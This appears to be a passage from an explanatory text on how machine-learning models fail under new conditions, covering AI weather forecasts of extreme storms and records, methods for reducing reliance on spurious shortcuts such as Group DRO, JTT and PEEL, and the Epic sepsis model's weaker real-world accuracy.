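The relation can also reverse, so that networks that do better on familiar data do worse on new data. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows this with networks trained to tell handwritten digits below 5 from the rest. The researchers coloured the digits and tied colour to label in 35% of one training set, 70% of another and 10% of the new test data. They put wrong labels on some of the training digits and trained networks of different widths until each fitted its training data perfectly, including the wrong labels. When few labels were wrong, the networks that did better on familiar data also did better on new data, but when many were wrong, they did worse on new data.

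More than 400 networks trained on satellite images showed the same reversal. It occurred only when the data contained a spurious pattern, here between region and label, and the networks memorised wrong labels. Without wrong labels, accuracy in old and new conditions rose together. The two also rose together, though the relationship was weaker, when the researchers stopped training early or otherwise kept the networks from memorising every wrong label.

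The proof concerns a linear classifier, which adds up weighted features and outputs "yes" if the total is positive. A few features determine the correct label and the rest are irrelevant. A mislabelled case has a label that conflicts with its relevant features, so the classifier can fit it only by using irrelevant features that happen to set that case apart. Memorising many mislabelled cases therefore leaves the classifier with small weights on many irrelevant features.

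These weights do little harm on familiar data, because the irrelevant features vary in both directions and mostly cancel out. Suppose there are k of them, each with a weight of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.3. Their combined effect is typically around

0.1 × 0.3 × √k

If new conditions move every one of these features by 0.25 against its weight, the total changes by

0.1 × 0.25 × k

With 100 irrelevant features, the first figure is 0.3 and the second is 2.5. If the classifier got a case right with a total of 1, it would usually still get it right in the old conditions but get it wrong in the new ones.

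More training data can make a classifier rely more on irrelevant features. If the share of wrong labels stays the same, a larger dataset contains more mistakes, and the classifier uses more irrelevant features to memorise them, even as it gets better at using the relevant ones. In the simulations, accuracy rose on familiar data and fell on new data as the dataset grew.

But those simulations are close to a worst case. Sanyal and colleagues constructed the shift after training, by moving each irrelevant feature against the weight the classifier had given it. There is no particular reason to expect natural changes to follow that pattern, and when the shift was unrelated to the weights, the usual positive relation returned. The labels in the satellite data were also unusually unreliable, because the researchers corrupted each one with a probability of 0.5. A developer with unreliable labels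 should avoid training a model until it fits every training example, and should not assume that the model with the best test score will be the best under new conditions.

### Storms left out of the training data

Weather forecasting is probably the best field for studying how models perform in new conditions, because learned models can be compared with models built on a known mechanism. A physics-based model uses equations for how air, heat and moisture move, and those equations still apply in a storm stronger than any on record. A learned model is a neural network fitted to past weather data, usually ERA5, a reconstruction of global weather that combines observations with a physical model. Learned models now beat physics-based ones on many average scores, but very few of the forecasts included in those averages are for extreme events.

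*Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a network could learn about the strongest storms from weaker ones. The researchers retrained FourCastNet, an early learned weather model, on five versions of the data from 1979 to 2015, with five random starts for each. The networks then forecast 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 that were in Category 5, the strongest class. Lower central pressure means a stronger storm. In ERA5, Category 3 storms have central pressures of roughly 988 hectopascals (hPa), and the researchers counted storms below 970 hPa as Category 5.

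| Removed from the training data | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Fairly good, but somewhat too weak |
| A random 25%, sparing strong storms | About the same |
| Every moment with tropical pressure below 988 hPa, also 25% | Pressure barely fell below 980 hPa |
| Such moments in the Western Pacific only | For storms there, many fell well below 970 hPa |
| Such moments in the North Atlantic only | For storms there, many fell well below 970 hPa |

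When a forecast began with a strong storm, the networks trained without strong storms made the dangerous error of predicting that it would weaken. Nothing in their output indicated that the forecast was unreliable. Their ordinary scores didn't reveal the problem either, because they forecast global weather, weaker storms and the paths of strong storms about as well as the other networks did.

Random removal was an important control. Without it, a critic could have blamed the failure on having 25% less data.

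Training on strong storms in one ocean helped the networks with storms in another, though they usually did less well than networks trained on the full data. The Western Pacific version matched the full version on only 3 of 13 storms. Storms outside the tropics did not help, even though the training data contained many with pressures below 988 hPa. Those storms get their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, while tropical cyclones get theirs from condensing moisture. An event can therefore be new to a network even if each measurement alone is within the range of its training data.

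The full network learned from similar storms without learning all the physics. Above the lowest layer of air in a real cyclone, the inward force from low pressure nearly balances the outward effects of rotation. The full network's forecasts broke this balance within about 200 kilometres of the centre, by about as much as forecasts from the network that failed. Sun and colleagues infer that the other network failed mainly because it lacked similar examples. They tested only one model, because training a single version took about a week on four powerful processors. They expect newer models to have the same limitation, since these learn in much the same way.

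### Forecasts of broken records

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, April 2026) reports a broader test. It compares three learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. A value counted as a record if it was more extreme than every ERA5 value for the same place and calendar month from 1979 to 2017. By this definition, 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. These totals count the same heatwave many times, at different places and hours.

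The learned models mostly had smaller errors than HRES across all the weather of 2020, but HRES had smaller errors on record-breaking weather at almost every lead time. The learned models forecast too few records, and their forecasts fell short by an amount that grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken. Zhang and colleagues concluded that these models have a structural problem with extrapolation, as if their forecasts had a soft cap near the most extreme training value. In a Karlsruhe Institute of Technology press release (KIT, 2026), co-author Sebastian Engelke called physics-based models "indispensable" for the most extreme events.

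Several papers disputed this later in the year, and much of their criticism concerns the choice of cases. GraphCast was trained to minimise squared error, so it forecasts roughly the average of the possible outcomes. Pangu-Weather and FuXi were trained to minimise absolute error, so they forecast roughly the median, a similar middle value. HRES is a single simulation, so it shows one possible course of the weather and may overshoot or undershoot.

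Suppose the record is 39°C and the afternoon's high is equally likely to be 36, 38, 40 or 42°C. The best forecast on average is 39°C. The table compares it with a constant forecast of 41°C.

| Forecast | Average squared error on all days | On record-breaking days only |
|---|---|---|
| 39°C | 5 | 5 |
| 41°C | 9 | 1 |

The second forecast is worse overall, but it looks far better than the first if testers keep only the days when the record was broken. Forecasting researchers call this the forecaster's dilemma, because testing this way rewards people for exaggerating. The first forecast also falls further short when the record is broken by more. It is 2 degrees too low on average on days above 39°C, and 3 degrees too low on days above 41°C.

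Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, prove the general point. If μ is the ideal average forecast of an outcome Z, and some outcomes fall on each side of a threshold u, then

μ − E(Z | Z > u) < 0

Raising u makes the difference more negative or leaves it the same. A shortfall that grows with the margin is therefore what a perfect average forecast would produce, and it isn't good evidence of a cap. (It isn't evidence against one either.)

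A comparison of two physics-based forecasts supports this explanation. Alongside HRES, the European Centre runs an ensemble of 50 simulations with small differences between them. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) found that for record-breaking heat, HRES predicted higher temperatures than the ensemble's average more than 80% of the time and had a much smaller error. Both forecasts rely on physical equations, so much of the difference must come from averaging.

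Zhang and colleagues knew about the dilemma and also reported errors on all cases, counted false alarms and misses, and compared forecasts on cases where both HRES and GraphCast had predicted a record. HRES still did better on records, so selection alone can't explain all their results.

### Two versions of the truth

Nobody has a perfect measurement of the temperature at every point on Earth, so researchers usually score forecasts against ERA5 or against the starting conditions of HRES, known as the operational analysis. Van Velthoven and colleagues compared the two for 2020 on a coarser grid. ERA5 contained 7,754 heat records and the operational analysis contained 4,102, but only 2,548 appeared in both.

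They then held the set of records constant, using ERA5, and changed only the data used to measure the errors, which are the typical errors of forecasts two days ahead.

| Records and forecast | Error against ERA5 | Error against the operational analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Heat, HRES | 2.27°C | 0.87°C |
| Heat, GraphCast | 1.42°C | 1.40°C |
| Wind, HRES | 1.35 m/s | 1.16 m/s |
| Wind, GraphCast | 1.59 m/s | 1.51 m/s |

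For heat, the more accurate forecast is the one that started from the data testers score against. For wind, HRES is more accurate against either dataset, so the weakness of the learned models looks more genuine there. That result still depends on the choice of cases, because GraphCast had the smaller wind error against ERA5 when both models had forecast a record.

Zhang and colleagues followed the common practice of scoring each model against its own reference estimate of the weather. They also scored HRES and operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather against the same operational analysis, and HRES again did better on record-breaking weather.

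### Scoring probabilities instead of single numbers

The comparison is fairer if both sides issue probabilities. The simplest score is the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability of a record and o is 1 if the record falls and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a record has a 10% chance of falling each day. A forecaster who always says 10% gets an average score of 0.09, and one who always says 90% gets 0.73. The score has to include every day, because if testers keep only the days with records, the scores become 0.81 and 0.01, and the worse forecaster appears better.

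To take the size of a record into account, researchers add up the Brier scores for every threshold above the old record u:

tail score = ∫ Brier score at threshold z dz, for z from u upward

Wessel and colleagues used scores of this kind to compare forecasts of heat over land in 2022 from the physics-based ensemble and two learned ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, a version of GenCast. Three days ahead, the learned ensembles' Brier scores for heat records were 24% and 21% better than the physics-based ensemble's. Depending on the lead time, 39–45% of the records were hotter than all 50 physics-based simulations, while 9–17% were hotter than every WeatherNext 2 forecast. A simple statistical correction of the physics-based ensemble reduced that share to 9–16%, so much of the gap was due to a bias that forecasters already know how to fix. The corrected ensemble still had worse Brier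 scores than the learned ones.

These results used the operational analysis, on which both learned models had been fine-tuned, so the researchers also checked them against observations from 5,778 weather stations. WeatherNext 2 kept an advantage of 10% at three days and 19% at three and a half days. The results against ERA5 were mixed.

Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four learned ensembles on the same year, mainly against ERA5. Two days ahead, all four had better tail scores than the physics-based ensemble, by 18–34% for heat records and 34–41% for cold. Three were also 16–19% better for wind, but the smallest, GenCast-mini, was 29% worse. Ten days ahead, the advantage for heat was 2–10%.

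A model can improve its tail score without getting better at forecasting the records that occur. About 99% of WeatherNext 2's gain for heat came from cases in which no record was broken, because it gave lower probabilities to records that never happened. Fewer false alarms are valuable, but a city that wants warning of the next deadly heatwave would need to know how much of the gain came from better forecasts of actual records.

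The older models in Zhang and colleagues' study also look better under a different score. In *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026) converted every single-number forecast into probabilities, using what had happened after similar forecasts from the same model. If the temperature tends to reach 41°C whenever a model forecasts 38°C, the forecast is biased but still informative. They then applied the tail score to these probabilities, and GraphCast beat HRES for every variable, type of monthly record and lead time they tried.

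Biegert and colleagues call this potential skill, and the qualification matters because they fitted the conversion to the same year they scored. The conversion can give probability only to values that occurred in the data it was fitted to, so a forecaster who had fitted it to earlier years could not have used it to predict a value outside the range of those years. In a parallel study of 2022, in which all models started from the same analysis, HRES did best at short lead times even by this score.

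### What the disagreement leaves standing

The later results do not contradict the experiment with missing storms, because a record temperature for London may be ordinary for Madrid, and a global model has learned from both. The evidence from records therefore shows that learned ensembles can forecast values that are new to a place. Wessel and colleagues explicitly leave open whether they can forecast something stronger than any similar event anywhere in their training data. Sun and colleagues found that FourCastNet could not.

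Newer models show a similar split on cyclones. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) found that FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, forecast the storm's position better than the physics-based ensemble for about 90% of 41 cyclones in 2025. But FGN underestimated peak winds at short and intermediate lead times, where the ensemble was closer. This makes sense because a storm's path depends mostly on large-scale winds that are common in the training data, whereas extreme strength is rare. Errors in the training data may also contribute, since ERA5 underestimates cyclone winds and FGN's storms stayed close to ERA5's in strength even after further training on the operational analysis.

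Engelke's statement therefore seems too broad for heat, since learned ensembles did at least as well in most of these comparisons, but it still seems reasonable for the peak winds of the strongest storms. The heat results come from 2022 alone, so they could differ in other years. Physics World reports that Zhang and Engelke's team is now evaluating probabilistic models too.

### Designing a test for new conditions

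These studies suggest how to test a model in other fields. Suppose a hospital uses a network to forecast how many beds it will need, and wants to know whether the forecasts would stay accurate in a severe epidemic. Its test data come from randomly chosen weeks, so nearly all of them are ordinary.

The hospital should retrain the network without all epidemic weeks, then test it on those weeks. It should also train a second network with the same number of ordinary weeks removed instead, to separate the effect of missing epidemics from the effect of having less data. The definition of an epidemic should follow what drives demand. A week when a train crash fills the beds is no substitute for one when an outbreak does, just as storms outside the tropics were no substitute for cyclones. If retraining takes too many resources, the next best test uses events from after the training period that go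 beyond anything similar in the training data, including data from other hospitals.

The score should emphasise high demand but include every week, so that false alarms count as well as misses. The weeks when demand was actually high are then worth examining separately, to describe how the model performed but not to choose between models. As with sites, the number of separate epidemics matters more than the number of patients. In Van Velthoven and colleagues' data, only 28 cases of heat in 2022 exceeded the old record by more than two local standard deviations, and some of those probably belonged to the same heatwave.

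The network's score should also be compared with that of a mechanistic baseline, which for beds could be a standard model of how infections spread from person to person. Both forecasts should use the same information and take the same form, since comparing an average with a single simulation caused much of the trouble in the weather studies. The baseline should also get the routine corrections its users would make in practice. If the network scores better in ordinary weeks and the infection model scores better in epidemics, the hospital will know when to use each.

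Testers should write down all these choices before anyone sees the results. Weather researchers got opposite rankings of the same forecasts by changing the reference data or the selection of cases, and each choice was defensible. A tester who tries several combinations and reports the most favorable one is again searching through many candidates. Where experts disagree about the right reference, testers can name two in the plan and commit to reporting the results for both. The scoring rule should also match the decision. If the hospital will open an extra ward whenever demand is likely to exceed 400 beds, the main score should assess the forecast probability that demand will exceed 400.

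## Reducing a model's reliance on shortcuts

After a test shows that a classifier relies on a shortcut, its developers can often train it to rely on the shortcut less. Their options depend on what they know. They may have a label for the shortcut on every training case, such as whether each X-ray shows a chest drain. They may suspect a shortcut but have no labels for it, or they may know only that the model fails on certain cases.

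Researchers often compare the methods on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto new backgrounds, in which a model has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land (Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues, *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, 2025). A model that relies on the background will therefore fail on the two rare groups, waterbirds on land and landbirds on water.

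### When the shortcut is labelled

The simplest method is rebalancing:

1. Sort the training cases into groups by class and shortcut, such as waterbirds on land.
2. Discard cases from the larger groups until all groups are the same size, or keep every case and weight it by one divided by the size of its group.
3. Train as usual.

Suppose a training set has 500 pictures of each kind of bird, with 475 in the common group and 25 in the rare one. Weighting makes each rare picture count 19 times as much as a common one, while discarding leaves only 100 pictures in total. Either way, the background no longer gives information about the bird.

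Group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO, changes the goal of training instead. Let R_G(h) be the average loss (a measure of error) of model h on group G, and π_G the group's share of the data. Ordinary training looks for the model that achieves

min over h of Σ π_G · R_G(h)

so a rare group hardly matters. Group DRO looks for the model that achieves

min over h of [ max over G of R_G(h) ]

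which is the model whose worst group does best. In practice, the algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Measure the loss in each group.
2. Raise the weight of the groups with the highest losses.
3. Adjust the model to reduce the weighted total.

This method can fail when a large network memorises the few rare cases. The loss is then close to zero in every training group, but the network still fails on new birds from the rare groups. Delzer and Bender explain that the method's developers therefore penalise large weights and stop training early. The developers also add C/√n to the loss of a group with n cases, where C is a constant, so a group of 25 gets an extra C/5 and a group of 475 only about C/22.

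A cheaper method, deep feature reweighting (DFR), retrains only the last layer:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way.
2. Assemble a small set with equal numbers from every group, preferably from cases that the network has not trained on.
3. Freeze the rest of the network and retrain the last layer on this set.

DFR assumes that the earlier layers have learned to recognise birds as well as backgrounds, and that the last layer merely gives the background too much weight. Alavi (2026) tested this assumption in *Peel, Don't Whack* with a method that also retrains only the last layer, but on edited pictures. On bird photographs, using a network pretrained on ImageNet, the method reached a worst-group accuracy of 95.7%, compared with 98.2% when the whole network was retrained. On pictures of cats and dogs with four artificial shortcuts, using a network trained from scratch, it reached only 19.0%,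 compared with 71.3% for retraining the whole network. The network trained from scratch had never properly learned to recognise the animals, so its earlier layers gave the last layer little useful information about them.

All these methods protect only the groups that somebody has listed. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) prove in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* that there is always some group whose omission makes Group DRO either pointless or risky. It is pointless if the ordinary model already satisfies the incomplete goal. Otherwise it is risky, because some model that satisfies the goal treats the omitted group worse than the ordinary model does.

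They also tried 15 corrective methods on records of heart patients, tuning them with labels for age but not sex, and measured accuracy for each combination of age and sex. Thirteen had lower worst-group accuracy than ordinary training, which scored 91.1%. One that resampled the data scored 35.4%. Ordinary training already did well here, so the methods had little to fix, but a developer who applies them as a precaution could make a model worse.

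### When the shortcut is suspected but not labelled

Just Train Twice (JTT) uses a first model's errors as a substitute for labels:

1. Train a first, fairly weak model.
2. Collect the training cases that it gets wrong.
3. Train a second model on data in which those cases appear many times.

If the first model relies on the background, most of the pictures it gets wrong should show birds in unusual places. But they will also include pictures with wrong labels, which the second model is then more likely to memorise.

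JTT also needs more labels than its description suggests, because developers need them to choose settings such as how many times to repeat the errors. JTT's developers chose these settings in 2021 using validation pictures with labelled backgrounds, and reported a worst-group accuracy of 86.7% on Waterbirds. Gourabathina and colleagues reran it without those labels and got 71.2%, barely better than ordinary training. On CelebA, a set of celebrity faces in which hair colour correlates with gender, worst-group accuracy was 81.1% with labels and 48.3% without them, compared with 57.6% for ordinary training. A developer who can label only a few hundred cases should probably reserve them for tuning.

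Someone who suspects a particular shortcut can also edit the inputs to break the correlation, for instance by moving each bird to a random background and keeping its label. Alavi's method, PEEL (Propose–Edit–Evaluate–Learn), turns this into a loop:

1. List possible edits, such as replacing the background or removing a watermark.
2. Apply them, and have a program reject results in which the bird itself has changed.
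3. Measure how much each kind of edit changes the classifier's output, compared with harmless edits such as cropping.
4. Audit a sample of the accepted pictures, and drop any kind of edit that too often changes the bird.
5. Retrain on the edited pictures, with a penalty if the model's answer changes when the edit is made.
6. Repeat until no edit has more effect than a harmless one.

In one test, the audit raised PEEL's worst-group accuracy from 85.6% to 98.2%. The list in that test included a bad edit that replaced the original bird with a bird of the other class but kept the old label.

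### When nobody knows the shortcut

Gourabathina and colleagues propose a method called MARLA, which looks for whatever the model's failures have in common:

1. Train a model in the ordinary way on 80% of the training data.
2. Weight each remaining case in proportion to e^(γ(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the model gives to the right answer and γ sets how strongly to favour hard cases.
3. Find the few directions in the network's final features along which the weighted cases vary most.
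4. Learn a correction to the model's output that can use only those directions.

The last restriction seems to improve worst-group accuracy, which on Waterbirds was 90.1% for MARLA and 82.0% for a version that could adjust the whole last layer. MARLA can't correct a failure that never occurs in the remaining 20%, and it will also give high weights to mislabelled cases.

Alavi's mistake-driven version of PEEL is designed to identify the shortcut a classifier uses. One AI model describes the pictures that the classifier gets wrong or classifies with low confidence, and those it gets right with high confidence. Another model turns the differences into hypotheses about the context, such as "lush, tropical background", and each hypothesis becomes an edit to test. The method identified the background as the shortcut on Waterbirds and gender as the shortcut on CelebA.

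A much simpler option is to change the learning rate, which controls how much each training step adjusts the network. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) found that networks trained with higher learning rates relied less on shortcuts across many datasets and network designs. They think this happens because these networks make confident errors on cases that contradict the shortcut, and training then corrects those errors strongly. Trying a few learning rates takes little work, but choosing the best one still requires a test on cases that contradict the shortcut.

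### What the methods gain and cost

The table gives accuracy on Waterbirds. The JTT score is from 2021 and is of historical interest, and the others are from 2026. The two groups of researchers trained their models differently, so small differences between their results mean little.

| Method | Background labels | Gourabathina and colleagues, worst group | Gourabathina and colleagues, average | Alavi, worst group |
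|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 69.1% | 84.1% | 74.1% |
| Group DRO | Yes | – | – | 86.3% |
| DFR | Yes | – | – | 92.2% |
| DFR | None | 89.0% | 92.2% | – |
| JTT, as reported in 2021 | For tuning | 86.7% | 93.3% | – |
| JTT, rerun | Yes | – | – | 80.6% |
| JTT, rerun | None | 71.2% | 88.9% | – |
| MARLA | None | 90.1% | 93.7% | – |
| PEEL, exact edits | None | – | – | 94.0% |
| PEEL, generated edits | None | – | – | 80.0% |

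Average accuracy rises along with worst-group accuracy here, probably because misleading backgrounds are much more common in the test pictures than in the training pictures. But average accuracy tends to fall when a model stops using a shortcut that is usually right. On a large set of chest X-rays, for example, MARLA raised worst-group accuracy from 41.7% to 75.3%, but average accuracy fell from 88.6% to 79.6%.

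PEEL's 94.0% is the highest score in the table, but it depends on exact edits, which are possible because the makers of Waterbirds assembled the pictures from separate birds and backgrounds. When an image generator made the edits instead, PEEL scored lower than Group DRO and DFR. The generator rarely damaged the bird, but on the benchmarks where Alavi could check, only 14–43% of the accepted edits changed the type of background. On CelebA, the generated edits didn't help. PEEL therefore seems a good choice only where developers can make reliable edits, as with a watermark or a scanner's border.

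### Several shortcuts at once

Removing one shortcut can make a model less accurate on cases where another shortcut misleads it. Researchers call this the Whac-A-Mole problem, after the arcade game. Alavi explains it with a simplified classifier that adds up the evidence from each feature and is right if the total is positive. Shortcuts that point to the right answer add to the total and misleading ones subtract from it, so removing a helpful shortcut can leave too little evidence to outweigh a misleading one.

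Suppose the bird's shape has a strength of 4, the background 6 and a watermark 3. The table shows the totals after training removes the model's reliance on one or both shortcuts.

| What misleads | Nothing removed | Watermark removed | Background removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the background | 4 − 6 + 3 = 1 | −2 | 7 | 4 |
| Only the watermark | 4 + 6 − 3 = 7 | 10 | 1 | 4 |
| Both | 4 − 6 − 3 = −5 | −2 | 1 | 4 |

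At first, the model correctly classifies pictures in which only the background is misleading, because the watermark offsets it. Removing the watermark's influence makes the model get these pictures wrong, even though the background's influence hasn't grown. The worst case still improves, from −5 to −2, and Alavi proves that removing a shortcut never lowers worst-group accuracy in this kind of model. Removing only the background's influence is enough for the model to get every group right, because the bird's shape then outweighs the watermark. It therefore makes sense to start with the strongest shortcut.

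Real photographs showed the same pattern. Alavi added a watermark to pictures like those in Waterbirds, and a model trained in the ordinary way had a worst-group accuracy of 66.5%. Breaking the link between the watermark and the label raised this to 85.8%, but accuracy on pictures where only the background was misleading fell from 91.9% to 86.2%. Breaking only the link between the background and the label raised worst-group accuracy to 93.4%, and breaking both links raised it to 98.2%.

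The side effects can be much larger. In pictures of cats and dogs with eight artificial shortcuts, removing four of them lowered accuracy by 42 points on pictures where only the other four were misleading. A developer who checks only one shortcut before and after a correction could easily miss this, so it is better to measure accuracy on every combination of the known shortcuts.

Bad edits also do more harm while other shortcuts remain. In the watermark test, when the edits addressed only the background and 5% of the edited pictures showed the wrong kind of bird, worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4%. Such errors train the model to rely less on the bird's shape, and it can still use the watermark instead. When the edits addressed both shortcuts, the model tolerated more errors.

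### Choosing a benchmark

Waterbirds is a poor guide to some other problems. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, looked at a 2023 comparison of 22 methods. DFR came first on Waterbirds but second to last on another image benchmark, NICO++, and across all the methods the two sets of scores were negatively correlated. Bell and colleagues propose three requirements for a valid benchmark:

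1. Ordinary training must do clearly worse on some groups than on others. Otherwise there is no problem to solve.
2. Different methods must get different worst-group scores.
3. The benchmark must agree with similar benchmarks more than with dissimilar ones.

To apply the third requirement, they needed a measure of similarity. They train one model in the ordinary way and another on data weighted by group, then compare how well the two predict the worst group's labels:

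K = log [ P(labels | pictures, weighted model) / P(labels | pictures, ordinary model) ]

A high K means that the shortcut accounts for much of the task's difficulty. K was 2.39 for CelebA and 1.32 for Waterbirds, but −0.47 for NICO++, where weighting made the predictions worse. This helps explain the disagreement, since NICO++ seems to be hard mainly for reasons other than the shortcut. Of the established benchmarks, ImageNetBG failed all three requirements. MNLI, a set of sentence pairs, failed the third, though its creators never intended it as a test of shortcuts.

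Bell and colleagues advise developers to calculate K for their own data, find the valid benchmark with the closest value, and use the method that does best there. The advice is sensible, but the evidence for it is thin. In a test on eight datasets, it gave the best result on five, including one tie, but beat the next best way of choosing by at most 1.1 points. On another dataset, it lost almost 8 points. Calculating K also requires labels for the shortcut. Developers who want a safe default could start with resampling, reweighting or Group DRO, which did fairly well on most of the benchmarks.

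### Eight examples of the exception

Most benchmarks contain far more exceptions to the shortcut than a small hospital would have. Delzer and Bender therefore tested five methods with only 800 training and 200 validation pictures. In most of their datasets, the shortcut held in 98% of cases in at least one class, so each rare group had 8 training and 2 validation pictures.

The method that did best most often was counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), which also edits inputs:

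1. An image generator changes a picture slightly until the classifier changes its answer.
2. An expert judges whether the picture now really belongs to the other class.
3. If it doesn't, the picture joins the training data with its original label.
4. The developers retrain the classifier on the enlarged data.

In one dataset, smiling faces usually had a bold watermark and unsmiling ones a faint one. The generator could make the classifier predict a smile for an unsmiling face by strengthening only the watermark. Once corrected, the picture became a new example of an unsmiling face with a bold watermark. The table gives worst-group accuracy on this dataset and two others. Group DRO and DFR had the true group labels.

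| Dataset | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling faces, watermark | 7.3% | 34.1% | 4.8% | 51.2% |
| Breast cancer in tissue, hospital's colour cast | 42.1% | 60.5% | 75.6% | 36.2% |
| Maturity of ovarian follicles, size | 48.1% | 70.8% | 66.7% | 66.7% |

CFKD had the highest average accuracy across the groups in six of nine tests and the second highest in two. These results probably overstate its advantage somewhat, because Bender helped to develop CFKD and the "expert" was a model trained on balanced data, which gave CFKD information that the other methods lacked. DFR was also at a disadvantage because it had to reuse the original training pictures. The networks had usually memorised these, so retraining the last layer changed little. DFR did better on the follicles, where the smallest group had 93 training pictures.

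With two validation pictures in each rare group, choosing settings was little better than guessing. If a developer tries 20 settings that each get 60% of such pictures right, and their errors are independent, at least one will almost certainly get both pictures in a group right by luck. With data this scarce, finding or making a few dozen more exceptions is likely to help more than switching algorithms.

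### Larger models and more varied data

Simply making a model larger does not reliably reduce its reliance on shortcuts. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 public models that match pictures with text, without training them further. It used CelebA to test one shortcut and UrbanCars to test two. In UrbanCars, a model has to tell city cars from country cars when both the background and a nearby object, such as a traffic light or a cow, may mislead it. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means two orderings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated.

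| | ImageNet, average accuracy | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the model | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Size of the training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

In comparisons between models that differed only in size, the larger ones were on average 2.6 points better on ImageNet but 4.2 points worse on the worst group of UrbanCars. The UrbanCars results varied widely, with the larger model doing better in 12 comparisons and the smaller in 13. ImageNet accuracy was also a poor guide to worst-group accuracy. Three models that scored between 83% and 85% on ImageNet had worst-group accuracies of 31%, 74% and 86% on UrbanCars.

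Data quality seemed to matter more. Models trained on one carefully filtered collection of about two billion pictures averaged 78.7% accuracy on the worst group of UrbanCars, against 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered collection of similar size. Sarridis and colleagues attribute the whole gap to filtering, which is probably too strong a claim because the two sets of models may also have differed in design. Still, comparisons between models of the same design also tended to favour larger and better-filtered data.

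Training a model on varied examples of shortcuts may help it avoid new ones. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, collected 124 kinds of misleading cue from picture questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly, such as an umbrella that suggests rain on a sunny day. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on most of the kinds and tested it on others. Its accuracy on the unseen kinds rose from 35.2% to 45.6% after training on one real picture of each training kind, and to 78.4% after training on ten artificial pictures of each.

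This is encouraging, but the test covered only about 25 kinds, and the model became about 14 points less accurate on ordinary questions. The obvious cue was wrong in all the artificial training pictures, so the model may have partly learned to discount obvious cues, which hurts accuracy when they are usually right. Mixing in pictures where the cue is correct could help, though it might reduce the gain.

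More data of the same kind helps only up to a point. Dharmasiri and colleagues found that models trained on small random samples of Waterbirds kept a high average accuracy while their worst-group accuracy fell substantially, so quantity does matter for the rare groups. But *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) found in experiments with coloured digits that worst-group accuracy stayed low, however many examples were added, when the link between colour and digit was equally strong throughout the training data. Accuracy improved when the strength of the link varied. A hospital whose model relies on chest drains would therefore probably gain more from a few hundred X-rays of untreated collapsed lungs than from many thousands more taken after treatment.

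## Running a system that relies on unexplained patterns

Developers can correct only the shortcuts they know about, so a model may still rely on others. Anyone who deploys it needs a way to notice when it fails and a plan for responding. A sepsis alarm that hundreds of American hospitals installed shows why.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that can damage the organs, and patients do better if doctors treat it early. Epic, which makes record-keeping software for hospitals, offers a model that repeatedly scores each inpatient's risk of sepsis. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, but Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan got 0.63 when they tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients, according to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021).

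The table gives their counts for a score of 6 or higher, which they treated as an alert.

| Hospital stays | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| With sepsis | 2,552 | 7% of stays |
| With an alert | 6,971 | 18% of stays |
| With both | 843 | 33% of sepsis cases, 12% of alerts |
| With both, where doctors were late with antibiotics | 183 | 7% of sepsis cases |

The model missed two thirds of the sepsis cases. Patients it flagged had a 12% chance of sepsis, which may still justify a quick look, but doctors had already treated most of the sepsis patients it caught. It raised 38 alerts for every patient whose treatment an alert could have sped up.

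Part of the gap comes from how Epic defined success. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic had trained the model to predict sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. Wong's team used a definition closer to the one in official statistics and excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) adds the suspicion that some of the model's inputs encode what doctors already think. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders tests and starts treatment, and a model that uses those orders as inputs can give the patient a high score without providing the doctor with any new information. This leakage is hard to detect in old records unless someone checks whether the doctor acted before the score rose.

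*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUCs for the model at other hospitals ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. A later meta-analysis by researchers at Northwell Health found an average AUC of 0.65, TechTarget reports.

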